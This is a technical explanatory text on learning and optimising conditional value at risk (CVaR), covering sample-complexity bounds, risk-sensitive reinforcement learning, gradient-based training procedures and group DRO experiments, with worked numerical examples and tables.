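Everything so far assumes a known range B, but financial losses or the damage from an accident may have no useful upper limit. Suppose the probability that a loss exceeds x falls like 1/x^1.5. At any α, the worst hundredth of the tail cases then contributes about 22% of the CVaR. A developer with 100 tail cases has on average one case from that hundredth, so the estimate depends heavily on the size of that one loss. If the probability falls like 1/x³, the worst hundredth contributes about 5%.

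Mulumudi and colleagues assume only that the average of L^(1+λ) is at most M, for some λ between 0 and 1. A finite variance corresponds to λ = 1, and a smaller λ allows heavier tails. Their bound on the excess CVaR of the trained model, compared with the best model in its class, has the form

(constant/α) × M^(1/(1+λ)) × ((d log n + log(1/δ))/n)^(λ/(1+λ))

where d measures how flexible the class of models is. At λ = 1 the error shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the data. At λ = 0.5 it shrinks like the cube root of 1/n, and halving it takes eight times the data. They also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on α, M and n, apart from logarithms.

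A single rare failure explains this rate. Suppose a failure has probability 1/n and the largest loss that the assumption permits, (Mn)^(1/(1+λ)). A sample of n cases misses it about 37% of the time, yet it adds (Mn)^(1/(1+λ))/(αn) to the true CVaR, which is the rate above without the constant and the logarithms. The factor is 1/α here, and √(1/α) for bounded losses, because the bound M allows larger losses when they are rarer. If no loss can exceed B and only a fraction α of cases have any loss, M at λ = 1 is at most αB², and the formula gives the bounded-loss rate, B/√(αn).

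The bound needs a correction at high confidence. For a single fixed model and the ordinary sample estimate, Mulumudi and colleagues state a version in which the error grows only with a power of log(1/δ). A counterexample has M = 1, λ = 0.5 and a failure with probability 0.002/n and the largest permitted loss. About one sample in 500 contains this failure, which raises the estimate by about 63/(αn^(1/3)). At 99.9% confidence, the error may exceed the stated bound of 3.9/(αn^(1/3)) in at most one sample in 1,000. A guarantee with only logarithmic growth needs an estimator that limits the influence of any single loss.

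One proposed estimator caps extreme losses, splits the data into blocks, computes the Rockafellar–Uryasev objective in each block and takes the median across blocks. A few corrupted or extreme observations can then distort only a few blocks. But for a developer worried about rare disasters, the extreme observations may be the important ones. If 500 cases from model B are split into ten blocks of 50, about six blocks on average contain no bad case, and the median is more likely than not to be 0. The method therefore needs enough data for each block to contain many tail cases.

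Holland and Haress studied CVaR learning with heavy tails in 2021 and 2022. According to Mulumudi and colleagues, Holland and Haress's results require independent data and a finite variance, which excludes the 1/x^1.5 tail. Mulumudi and colleagues also cover data with correlations that fade quickly over time, where n cases count as about n/log n independent ones. Their most discouraging result is that a single observation can make training choose the wrong model, even when one model is clearly best on the true distribution. The probability of this falls only as a power of n.

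### Regret in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent collects its data by acting, so it suffers losses while it learns. Regret is the sum over K episodes of the gap between the best policy's CVaR and that of the policy the agent used. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) studies static CVaR, which is the CVaR of an episode's total return as seen from its start. The paper begins with bandit problems, where each episode is a single choice among A actions. It proves that for any algorithm and any α below 1/2, some bandit problem gives expected regret of at least a constant times √(AK/α), once K is large enough. For average reward, the corresponding rate is √(AK).

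The proof uses two actions that are hard to tell apart. In terms of losses, one action has a loss of 1 with probability α and 0 otherwise, so its CVaR is 1. The other has a loss of 1 with probability α − ε, so its CVaR is (α − ε)/α = 1 − ε/α. The CVaRs differ by g = ε/α, but the KL divergence between the two loss distributions is only about ε²/α per trial. Telling the actions apart therefore takes about α/ε² trials, which equals 1/(αg²).

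At α = 0.01, two actions with failure rates of 1% and 0.9% have CVaRs of 1 and 0.9. Each action needs about 75,000 trials for the difference in failure rates to be twice its standard error. Failure rates of 50% and 40% give the same gap of 0.1 in average loss, and detecting it to that standard takes only about 200 trials of each action. If an agent spreads K episodes over A actions, CVaR gaps up to about √(A/(αK)) are too small to detect, and a gap of that size adds up to about √(AK/α) over K episodes.

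Wang and colleagues also gave an algorithm that matches this rate up to logarithmic factors. It estimates the CVaR of returns for each action, adds a margin for uncertainty, and chooses the action with the highest total. For returns between 0 and 1 and an action tried N times, the margin is √(2ℓ/(αN)) + ℓ/(αN), where ℓ = log(AK/δ), so αN is again the effective sample size. With several steps and S states, the lower bound becomes √(SAK/α). Their algorithm reaches this bound if returns have a continuous distribution whose density stays above some minimum. Otherwise, it guarantees only √(SAK)/α.

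### The cost of caution at every step

Iterated CVaR applies CVaR at each step to the outcomes that may follow, so risk aversion compounds over an episode. In a five-step episode, which has four transitions, the objective at α = 0.05 can depend on a sequence in which every transition is among the worst 5%. Such a sequence may have a probability of 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000.

Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, analysed an agent that has to reach these states by acting. Let H be the number of steps and w the smallest probability with which any policy visits a state that it can reach. The number of episodes their algorithm needs includes a factor of the smaller of 1/w and 1/α^(H−1), divided by α². Their lower bounds show that some such factor is unavoidable. In one construction, the agent moves along a chain of states, continuing to the next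 with probability μ, which is larger than α. At the end of the chain, it chooses between two actions with failure probabilities α and α − η. If μ = 0.1 and the end is four moves away, the agent gets to try one of these actions in only one episode in 10,000 on average.

With a simulator that can start from any state, an algorithm needs no samples to reach that state. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025) studies this setting, with the value of a reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. To come within ε of the best value, its method needs at most about SA/(α²(1−γ)⁴ε²) samples. The paper's lower bound is (1−γα)SA/(α(1−γ)⁴ε²). Neither bound grows exponentially with the length of the task, but for small α they differ by a factor of 1/α. When α is at least γ, the requirement is the same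 as for average reward.

In *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) claim that 1/α² is the correct dependence on α for iterated CVaR, but their proof doesn't establish this for small α. It compares actions that lead to a bad state with probability about (1−α)/2. At α = 0.05 that is 47.5%, so the worst 5% of outcomes are all bad for every action and the CVaRs are identical. The comparison works only when α is at least 1/3. If the bad state instead has probability about α, as in the bandit proof, the same argument yields 1/α, and the gap left by Deng and colleagues remains.

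The table shows how the number of samples needed for a fixed accuracy grows as α falls, ignoring other factors. A regret factor of √(1/α) corresponds to a factor of 1/α in the number of samples.

| Work | Form of CVaR | Source of data | Samples any method needs | Samples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Static | Episodes | 1/α | 1/α for continuous returns, otherwise 1/α² |
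| Du and colleagues | Iterated | Episodes | 1/(αw) or 1/α^(H−1), depending on the problem | 1/α² times the smaller of 1/w and 1/α^(H−1) |
| Deng and colleagues | Iterated | Simulator | 1/α | 1/α² |
| Mortensen and Talebi | Iterated | Simulator | 1/α² claimed, 1/α supported for small α | 1/α² |

The factors of 1/α² in the simulator results come from the cruder argument about the range of (L − η)+/α. Learning with a simulator takes fewer samples than Du and colleagues' agent needed, but this comparison is also weak evidence about the algorithms, because the agent had to find the dangerous states itself.

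As α approaches 0, these formulas go to infinity, but the amount of data needed can stay finite. If every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min, and α is no larger than p_min, the agent only has to see each possible next state once. Deng and colleagues show that about SA/p_min samples are then enough, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the desired accuracy. But this requires knowing p_min. Mortensen and Talebi prove that if failures can be arbitrarily rare, no finite number of samples guarantees a near-optimal policy for the worst case. For example, a failure with a probability of one in a million has more than a one in ten chance of not occurring in two million trials.

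### Comparing two models

To check whether a measured difference in CVaR is real, a developer can fix α before looking at any results, because choosing the α at which one model looks best biases the comparison. The developer can then count the expected tail cases, αn, where n is the number of independent cases of the kind over which the tail is taken. For a tail over prompts, 1,000 answers to each of 20 prompts are 20 cases, and at α = 0.05 only one is in the tail. With ten tail cases, the standard error can reach about a third of the range of losses, so it is better to collect more data or use a larger α.

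The developer then needs a confidence interval from data not used in training. For each test case, the developer computes η + (L − η)+/α, with η at the sample VaR. The average of these values is the estimated CVaR, and their standard deviation divided by √n is its approximate standard error. To compare two models on the same cases, the developer subtracts one model's value from the other's on each case and computes the standard error of the mean difference.

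Suppose losses are 0 or 1, α is 0.01, and on 10,000 test cases one model fails 60 times and the other 50. The tail is the worst 100 cases, so the estimated CVaRs are 0.60 and 0.50. If the models fail on entirely different cases, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.11 to 0.31, and the data don't show which model is better. If they share 45 failures, the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.19, and the evidence narrowly favours the second model. A developer who compares 20 models needs wider intervals, because the lowest of 20 noisy CVaR estimates is probably too low.

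This approximation is unreliable when the tail contains few informative cases. If removing the single worst case changes the estimate substantially, the interval is probably too narrow. If all n test losses are 0, the computed standard error is also 0, even though the true CVaR is still uncertain. The rate of nonzero losses is then below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so the CVaR is below about 3B/(αn). For n = 100, α = 0.05 and losses of up to 100, this limit is 60, well above model B's true CVaR of 20.

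## Minimising the tail loss by gradient descent

Measuring the tail loss of a trained model takes many test cases. Training is harder because the algorithm has to estimate the tail loss again at every step from one batch of examples.

### Two standard procedures

Joint descent applies gradient descent to the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, η + E[(L − η)+]/α, and adjusts the threshold η along with the model's parameters:

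1. Draw a random batch of n training examples and compute the loss on each.
2. Give a weight of 1/(αn) to every example with a loss above η, and a weight of 0 to the rest.
3. Multiply each example's gradient by its weight, add up the results, and move the parameters a small step against the sum.
4. Count the m examples above η and change η by the step size times m/(αn) − 1. The threshold rises if more than αn examples exceed it and falls if fewer do.
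5. Repeat with a new batch.

The alternative is to train on the top fraction of each batch, which needs no stored threshold:

1. Draw a random batch of n examples and compute the loss on each.
2. Keep the αn examples with the largest losses, or the single largest if αn is below 1.
3. Average their gradients and move the parameters a small step against the average.
4. Repeat with a new batch.

Suppose a batch of eight examples has losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 2 and 4, and α = 0.25. The last two examples make up the top quarter, so each gets a weight of 1/2 and the other six get zero. Training on the average loss would give every example a weight of 1/8. The batch's CVaR is 3 and its average loss is about 0.96.

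Joint descent makes the same change to the model if η lies between 0.5 and 2, since 1/(αn) is then 1/2 for the same two examples. Other thresholds give different steps:

| Threshold η | Examples above it | Total weight on their gradients | Change in η at a step size of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 | 2.5 | +0.15 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

### Noisy gradients and a badly placed threshold

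Both procedures compute losses for the whole batch and then discard most of them. At α = 0.05, the gradient from a batch of 100 is about as noisy as the gradient of the average loss on a batch of five. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) prove in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the variance of the top-fraction gradient is at most a constant times G²/(αn), where G is the size of the largest gradient of any single example.

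The noise is easiest to see in joint descent with one example per step. If η is at the VaR and α = 0.05, 19 examples out of 20 leave the model unchanged, and the twentieth moves it 20 times as far as average training would. η falls by one step size on each of the 19 and rises by 19 step sizes on the twentieth. Curi, Levy and colleagues, in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, found that joint descent on neural networks usually caused numerical overflow at the learning rates that worked for average training, so they had to use much smaller rates and therefore more steps.

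Choosing a step size for η is a separate problem. In the last row of the table, η starts at 5 and has to fall below 4 before any example affects the model, which takes about ten batches. Meng and Gower (2023), in *A Model-Based Method for Minimizing CVaR and Beyond*, trace the difficulty to units. If a developer switches from measuring losses in euros to cents, every gradient of the model's parameters becomes 100 times larger, so the parameters' step size should be 100 times smaller. The threshold η has to change by 100 times as much, but its gradient, 1 − m/(αn), stays the same, so its step size should be 100 times larger. The ratio of η's step size to the parameters' step size should therefore grow by a factor of 10,000, and no single step size suits both across different loss functions.

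The formula also has a kink where the loss equals the threshold, because the slope of (L − η)+ jumps from 0 to 1 there. With a finite training set, the best threshold is often at such a point. In the batch of eight at α = 0.3, αn is 2.4 and the best η is 0.5. The gradient of η is −0.25 just below 0.5 and +0.17 just above it. Since the gradient does not shrink as η approaches the best value, a fixed step size makes η move back and forth across 0.5, and the example with that loss switches between full weight and none. Shrinking the step size over time stops the oscillation but slows training.

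Joint descent can still work well on simple models. Soma and Yoshida (2020), in *Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk*, trained linear and logistic regression models on small standard datasets and the MNIST handwritten digits, using batches of 512. They compared average training, top-fraction training and joint descent with the kink smoothed. Smoothed joint descent reached a much lower CVaR than average training and a slightly lower one than top-fraction training. At α = 0.05, a batch of 512 has about 26 tail examples, enough to average out much of the noise. Soma and Yoshida chose each method's settings by average validation loss instead of CVaR, so the small lead over top-fraction training may not hold with different tuning.

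### The bias of small batches

Top-fraction training underestimates CVaR on average when it computes it from small batches, a problem that joint descent avoids. Model B, for example, has a loss of 100 on 1% of cases and 0 on the rest, so its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 20. In a batch of 20, top-fraction training keeps only the example with the highest loss. About 82% of batches (0.99²⁰) lack the rare case and give an estimate of 0, and the other 18% give 100, so the average estimate is about 18 instead of 20.

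This bias can change which model training prefers. A model with a loss of 19 on every case has a CVaR of 19, which is lower than model B's. Training on batches of 20 would still favour model B, because the batch objective is 18 for model B and 19 for the other model. More batches of the same size don't help, because every step minimises the wrong objective. In 36% of batches (0.95²⁰), none of the 20 examples belongs to the worst 5% of cases, so the procedure trains on an example from outside the tail. The procedure in effect minimises a spectral risk measure whose weights rise smoothly towards the worst cases instead of jumping at the VaR.

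Joint descent carries its threshold η over from batch to batch. If η is right, a batch without tail examples adds nothing to the model's gradient, and the gradient is correct on average over batches.

The bias is much larger when the rare failure fills the whole tail. At α = 0.01, model B's true CVaR is 100, but the average estimate depends heavily on the batch size:

| Batch size | Expected tail examples, αn | Average estimate |
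|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 18 |
| 100 | 1 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 88 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 96 |

Levy and colleagues prove that the bias never exceeds a constant times B/√(αn), where B is the range of the losses, and that it can be that large when the losses take only two values. If losses vary continuously around the VaR, the bias shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n.

To keep the bias below ε in the worst case, a batch therefore needs about B²/(αε²) examples. Gradient descent needs about 1/ε² steps, so the total is of the order of 1/(αε⁴) gradient evaluations. Levy and colleagues reduce this with a technique called multilevel Monte Carlo, which usually draws a small batch and occasionally a large one:

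1. Choose a level J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4 and so on, up to a maximum.
2. Draw a batch of 2^J × n₀ examples, where n₀ is a small starting size.
3. Compute the top-fraction gradient on the first n₀ examples.
4. Compute the top-fraction gradient on the whole batch, and subtract the average of the gradients on its two halves. This difference estimates how much the gradient changes when the batch doubles.
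5. Divide the difference by the probability of drawing level J, and add it to the gradient from step 3.

On average, the corrections for all the doublings add up, so the result has the same bias as if every step used the largest batch. With n₀ = 10 and a largest batch of 10,240, the method uses 110 examples per step on average.

The next table compares the number of gradient evaluations each method needs to come within ε of the lowest CVaR on N training examples when the loss is convex. It leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. The last column gives each count divided by the count for average training, with α = 0.01 and N = 1 million.

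| Method | Gradient evaluations | Relative to average training |
|---|---|---|
| Average training | 1/ε² | 1 |
| CVaR, using all the data at every step | N/ε² | 1,000,000 |
| CVaR, joint descent | 1/(α²ε²) | 10,000 |
| CVaR, multilevel Monte Carlo | 1/(αε²) | 100 |
| CVaR, lower bound for any method | 1/(αε²) | 100 |

In practice, plain batches did better than the theoretically optimal method. Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks for two tasks, one using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the other using 60,000 handwritten digits mixed with 600 typed ones. They timed how long each method took to come within 2% of the best training objective. The ImageNet results below are for an objective that penalises the χ² divergence, and the paper reports similar results for CVaR.

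| Batch size | Passes through the data | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 850 |
| 50 | 5 | 116 |
| 500 | 5 | 29 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 16.5 |
| 50,000 | 22 | 50 |
| All images | 180 | 380 |

The multilevel method never reached the 2% target on either task because its gradients were too noisy. The bias of ordinary batches was less harmful than the worst-case bound suggests, and for most objectives it was already small at batch sizes just above 10. Levy and colleagues found that the estimates were about as biased as the theory predicts, but the models that minimised the biased and the true objectives were more alike than they expected. A bias that lowers every model's estimate by a similar amount does not change their ranking. Model B and the constant model are an unfavourable pair because only one of them has a rare failure.

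The tail objectives reduced the loss on the worst group of digits by 17.5% to 27% compared with training on the average loss, with little or no harm to average performance. On ImageNet, they reduced the loss on the ten worst classes by 5–10% and raised accuracy on those classes by about four points. But they also raised the average loss by up to 10% and lowered overall accuracy by about one point.

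### Sampling hard examples more often

The training algorithm can draw difficult examples more often, instead of drawing examples at random and discarding most of them. But identifying the difficult examples requires computing losses first, and the set of difficult examples changes as the model learns.

Curi and colleagues treat this as a game between two parts of an algorithm, which they call ADA-CVAR. The learner adjusts the model to reduce the loss, and the sampler adjusts the probabilities of drawing each example to increase it. The game is the reweighting definition of CVaR, in which the worst permitted reweighting puts equal weight on the k = αN hardest examples. Each round has four steps:

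1. The sampler draws example i with probability qᵢ.
2. The learner takes an ordinary gradient step on that example, without multiplying by 1/α.
3. The sampler computes the example's new loss and divides it by qᵢ, to compensate for examples that it draws rarely.
4. The sampler multiplies the example's stored weight by the exponential of this number times a step size.

No probability may exceed 1/k, so the sampler can't simply make the probabilities proportional to the weights. Curi and colleagues turn the weights into probabilities with a determinantal point process, which here is a distribution over sets of k examples where each set's probability is proportional to the product of its members' weights. The sampler draws a set, then picks one of its members uniformly at random. An example is in the set with probability at most 1, so it is picked with probability at most 1/k.

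With the eight losses above, k is 2. If the two hard examples each have weight 9 and the others weight 1, the sampler draws each hard example 33% of the time and each of the others about 6% of the time. As the hard examples' weights grow, each one's probability approaches 50%, which is its weight in CVaR. Early in training, the probabilities are nearly equal and the method is close to training on the average loss.

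Curi and colleagues tested ADA-CVAR on 14 regression and classification datasets with linear models at α = 0.01, and on three image collections with neural networks. They compared it with average training, joint descent and a smoothed form of joint descent. On the image tasks, ADA-CVAR matched the accuracy of average training and had a lower CVaR. In one comparison, it reached 85% training accuracy after 7 passes through the data, while average training needed 9, smoothed joint descent needed 21, and plain joint descent never got above 70%.

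Accuracy is a questionable measure of joint descent, however, because its objective is the CVaR of the loss. On the linear classification tasks, joint descent had a lower CVaR than ADA-CVAR but poor accuracy, because its predictions were close to uniform. Such predictions can be optimal for CVaR. With two classes, a model that always predicts 50% has a logarithmic loss of 0.69 on every case, so its CVaR is 0.69 at any α. A classifier that gives the true class a probability of 10% in one case out of 100 has a loss of 2.3 on that case, and a CVaR of at least 2.3 at α = 0.01, even if it is nearly perfect elsewhere. Curi and colleagues' ADA-CVAR sampler appears to give more useful classifiers partly because it minimises CVaR less fully.

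ADA-CVAR stores a weight for every training example, so it needs a fixed list of examples. Randomly cropping and flipping images keeps producing new examples, so Curi and colleagues gave all altered versions of an image a single weight. Levy and colleagues also point out that the bound on ADA-CVAR's number of steps grows roughly like N/ε², as it does for training on all the data at every step, although the method performs better than joint descent in practice.

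Asness, Keith and colleagues (2026) combine adaptive sampling with smoothing in *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk*. They keep each example's probability strictly between 0 and the cap of 1/(αN), because an example with a probability of exactly 0 would never be drawn again and the algorithm could settle on the wrong tail. Their method stores a number sᵢ for each example and sets its probability to the cap times 1/(1 + e^(−sᵢ)). It alternates between improving the model on a smoothed version of CVaR, using examples drawn mostly from the current tail, and updating the sᵢ. Each update raises sᵢ for examples with high losses and lowers it for the others, then shifts all the values together so that the probabilities still add up to 1. The updates get larger from round to round, so the smoothing fades and the probabilities approach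 the exact CVaR weights.

Asness and colleagues prove that the method converges for convex losses and report that it beats other stochastic methods on portfolio choice and support vector machines. They did not test it on neural networks.

### Smoothing the kink

The simplest form of smoothing replaces (x)+ in the formula, where x = L − η, with a smooth curve. One choice is ε × log(1 + e^(x/ε)), which is close to (x)+ when x is far from 0. The example's weight then becomes 1/(αn) times 1/(1 + e^(−x/ε)), which rises gradually from 0 to 1/(αn) as the loss passes the threshold, instead of jumping. In the batch of eight with η = 1 and ε = 0.5, the example with a loss of 2 gets 88% of the full weight, and the one with a loss of 0.5 gets 27%. More examples therefore contribute to the gradient.

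A larger ε gives a smoother objective that is further from CVaR. Soma and Yoshida state that the smoothed CVaR exceeds the true one by at most ε, but the formula divides the curve by α, so the error grows as α shrinks. For a model with the same loss on every case, the error at α = 0.05 is about 4ε. In general, the error is at most ε/α.

Levy and colleagues smooth the weights directly. They choose the weights that maximise the weighted average loss minus λ times a KL divergence, which penalises very uneven weights. The result is below the true CVaR by at most λ × log(1/α), or about 3λ at α = 0.05. This objective has no kinks, so they can use accelerated gradient descent, which builds up speed over successive steps and benefits from the lower noise of larger batches.

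### The stochastic prox-linear method

Meng and Gower's stochastic prox-linear method keeps the kink in the objective but changes the update step. Ordinary joint descent approximates the whole objective with a straight line at the current point. If an example's loss is slightly above η, the line keeps falling after the loss has crossed the threshold, where the true objective is flat. The prox-linear method approximates only the loss with a straight line and keeps the exact (L − η)+ around it.

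For one example with loss L and gradient g, the step is

parameters ← parameters − λ₁ × c × g

η ← η − λ₂ + λ₂ × c

where c is the smaller of 1/α and (L − η + λ₂)+ / (λ₁‖g‖² + λ₂). Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the step sizes of the parameters and the threshold, and ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. Joint descent has the same form but always uses c = 1/α for an example above the threshold.

Take a linear loss with L = 2, threshold η = 1.9, α = 0.05, ‖g‖ = 1 and both step sizes equal to 0.1. Joint descent uses c = 1/α = 20, so the loss falls from 2 to 0 and the threshold jumps from 1.9 to 3.8, far above where it should be. The prox-linear method computes c = 0.2/0.2 = 1, so the loss falls to 1.9, the threshold stays at 1.9, and the example lands exactly at the kink. If the loss is far above η, c reaches 1/α and the two methods take the same step.

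An improved version, SPL+, also accounts for the units of the loss. It multiplies the threshold's step size by the average loss at the start of training and divides the parameters' step size by the same average. A single number λ, 1 by default, then controls both step sizes.

Meng and Gower compared the methods at α = 0.05 on nine artificial problems, which combined three loss functions with three kinds of noise. They ran each method for 100,000 steps and varied λ from one millionth to 10,000. For the squared and logistic losses, the prox-linear methods came close to the best CVaR over a much wider range of λ than joint descent did. For the absolute loss, the ranges hardly differed. On two real regression datasets, λ = 1 was at or near the best value for SPL+, but on two real classification datasets it was not. Well-tuned joint descent reached similar results, so the benefit is mainly that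 developers spend less time searching for a step size. The theoretical error bounds for both methods fall like 1/√T after T steps and still contain a factor of 1/α.

### What convexity guarantees, and what neural networks lose

Linear regression, logistic regression and support vector machines have convex losses, so joint descent on them can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Soma and Yoshida prove that one pass of joint descent over n examples, followed by averaging the parameters over all steps, gives an expected CVaR within a constant times 1/(α√n) of the best possible. The guarantees of Levy and colleagues, Meng and Gower, and Asness and colleagues also assume convex losses.

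Most of these guarantees do not hold for neural networks. Averaging the parameters of two good networks may produce a bad one. Curi and colleagues' guarantee for networks assumes that the learner can nearly minimise any weighted average of the training losses. They acknowledge that this is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known, but rely on the observation that gradient descent usually finds good solutions.

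For nonconvex losses, Soma and Yoshida also give a bound, but only on the gap between the formula's value at the learned threshold η and the model's true CVaR. A small gap means that η suits the model, and even an untrained network would have one if its threshold were well chosen. The bound shrinks like 1/n^(1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many examples.

Levy and colleagues' bounds on the bias and noise of a batch don't depend on convexity, so a developer can use them to choose the batch size for a neural network. To check whether gradient descent succeeded, the developer can train a second network on the average loss and compare the two networks' CVaRs on the whole training set, using the best η for each. If the tail-trained network does not have the lower CVaR, the optimiser has failed to minimise the CVaR, and more data or a different α may not fix the problem.

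## When tail training returns the same model as average training

Tail training can return the same model as average training even if the optimiser works perfectly. This happens when the loss depends only on whether an answer is right or wrong, or when a network fits every training example.

### Losses of 0 or 1

Take a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input, and give each case a loss of 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. CVaR is the average loss under the worst permitted reweighting, which multiplies the probability of every misclassified case by 1/α, or by less if those cases would otherwise hold more than all the probability. Therefore

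CVaR(α) = min(1, error rate/α)

Under zero-one loss, the CVaR of the worst fraction α of examples is the error rate divided by α, capped at 1. It never falls as the error rate rises, so the classifier with the lowest error rate also has the lowest CVaR. At α = 0.05, error rates of 2% and 3% give CVaRs of 0.4 and 0.6. Error rates of 6% and 20% both give a CVaR of 1, so CVaR does not distinguish between them.

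Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Boosted CVaR Classification*. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) had already proved the same for DRO with a limit on a divergence. Under the KL limit of 0.5 used in their experiments, an error rate of 10% becomes a worst-case error rate of about 50%, and 20% becomes about 66%, but the models keep the same ranking. Holland's result for quantiles and optimized certainty equivalents, described earlier, extends the point to most other tail criteria.

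The argument assumes that the classifier is deterministic, that every error counts the same, and that average training minimises the error rate itself. The last assumption rarely holds, because gradient descent needs a surrogate loss that changes gradually, such as the logarithmic loss. For two-class problems trained on such surrogates, Hu and colleagues proved that average training with a steeper loss could also converge to any solution that DRO training converges to. For CVaR, the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives this steeper loss as (L − η)+/α, with η fixed at its final value. Minimising it may produce a different model from minimising the ordinary loss, but the model is still optimised for the training distribution and is more sensitive to outliers.

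It can also be a poor guide to accuracy, as it was when joint descent produced near-uniform predictions. If η ends up above the loss of an even split between two classes, training does not correct examples that the model gets only slightly wrong.

Hu and colleagues compared average training with KL-limited DRO on eight classification datasets, using linear models. Average training had the lower test error on all eight. By their theorem, it therefore also had the lower worst-case error, which DRO is supposed to reduce. The theorem also implies that picking hyperparameters by the CVaR of validation errors amounts to picking them by validation accuracy.

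### Flags of harm and graded losses

The same formula applies to any yes-or-no flag of harm, including catastrophe. Suppose a monitor marks each of a system's answers as harmful or harmless, and 0.2% are harmful. At α = 0.01, the CVaR over answers is 0.2, and halving the frequency of harm halves the CVaR. The tail objective is 100 times the average, so a developer could get the same effect by raising the step size. If the frequency is above 1%, the CVaR is 1, and a small improvement does not change it.

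The equivalence fails when losses can differ in severity. Model A from earlier has a loss of 1 on every case. Suppose another model has a loss of 90 on 1% of cases and 0 on the rest. Average training prefers this second model because its average loss is 0.9, but tail training at α = 0.05 prefers model A because its CVaR is 1 and the second model's is 18. The two objectives could therefore return different models if the monitor scored the harm of each answer from 0 to 100. The equivalence also fails if a case is a prompt and its loss is the share of harmful answers to it, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

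Even when CVaR training changes the model, it may not improve it for every case. In *On the Calibration of Conditional-Value-at-Risk*, Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024) split the loss into a calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from actual frequencies, and a refinement error, which measures how poorly the predictions separate the outcomes. They show that minimising CVaR improves both in the tail at the expense of the other cases. In their simulation of a rare disease, average training had a calibration error of 6.4% over the whole population and 21.1% among patients with the disease. CVaR training reduced these to 3.7% and 7.5%.

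They also remark that the average calibration and refinement errors can only improve. The two errors can't both improve, because they add up to the average loss, which average training already minimises. If average training reached that minimum in the simulation, the gain in calibration must have come with worse refinement.

### Groups that the developer knows in advance

Suppose two classifiers each get 5% of cases wrong. The first spreads its errors evenly, and the second makes all of them in a group with 10% of the data. At α = 0.1, both have a CVaR of 0.5. The error rate in the group is 5% for the first classifier and 50% for the second, but CVaR doesn't reflect this difference because the tail can be any set of cases.

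Hu and colleagues proposed reweighting groups specified by the developer, with every case in a group getting the same weight. The objective then depends on which groups the errors fall in. The table shows test error percentages on four of their datasets, with the classes as the groups. The shifted columns give the error under the worst change in class frequencies within the KL limit.

| Dataset | Average training | DRO over cases | DRO over classes | Average training, shifted | DRO over cases, shifted | DRO over classes, shifted |
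|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Letter | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| MNIST | 10.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 15.9 | 13.8 |
| Satimage | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |

On the first two datasets, shifted error fell substantially while ordinary error rose by a few points. On Satimage, ordinary error rose with no reduction in shifted error. The developer also has to know which groups matter, and CVaR was appealing because it doesn't require that knowledge.

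### Networks that fit every training example

A large neural network can often reach near-zero loss on every training example. Its average loss, CVaR and worst-group loss on the training set are then all near zero, whichever objective the developer chose. Its remaining failures are on new data, and reweighting the training losses cannot reveal them.

The clearest experiments are on group DRO, which minimises the largest average loss of any group in a list. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used three datasets in which a shortcut works for most examples:

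- Waterbirds has 4,795 images of waterbirds and landbirds, mostly against matching backgrounds. The smallest group is 56 waterbirds on land.
- CelebA has 162,770 photographs of celebrities, which the model labels as blond or dark-haired. The smallest group is 1,387 blond men.
- MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the model decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never". The smallest group is 1,521 pairs where the second sentence has a negation but does follow.

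The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After each batch, it multiplies a group's weight by the exponential of a step size times the group's loss. It scales the gradient of each example by the weight of its group. This adds less than 5% to the running time.

With standard settings, average training correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group. Average test accuracy was also high (97.3% on Waterbirds), but test accuracy on the worst group, shown in the table, was low.

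| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, average loss | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Standard settings, group DRO | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on parameters, average loss | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| Strong penalty on parameters, group DRO | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| Early stopping, average loss | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Early stopping, group DRO | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |
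| Tuned, average loss | 63.7 | 47.8 | 66.4 |
| Tuned, small groups sampled more often | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 |
| Tuned, group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |

Under standard settings, group DRO performed almost the same as average training on CelebA and MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues describe the Waterbirds result the same way, but group DRO was ahead by 17 points on that dataset.

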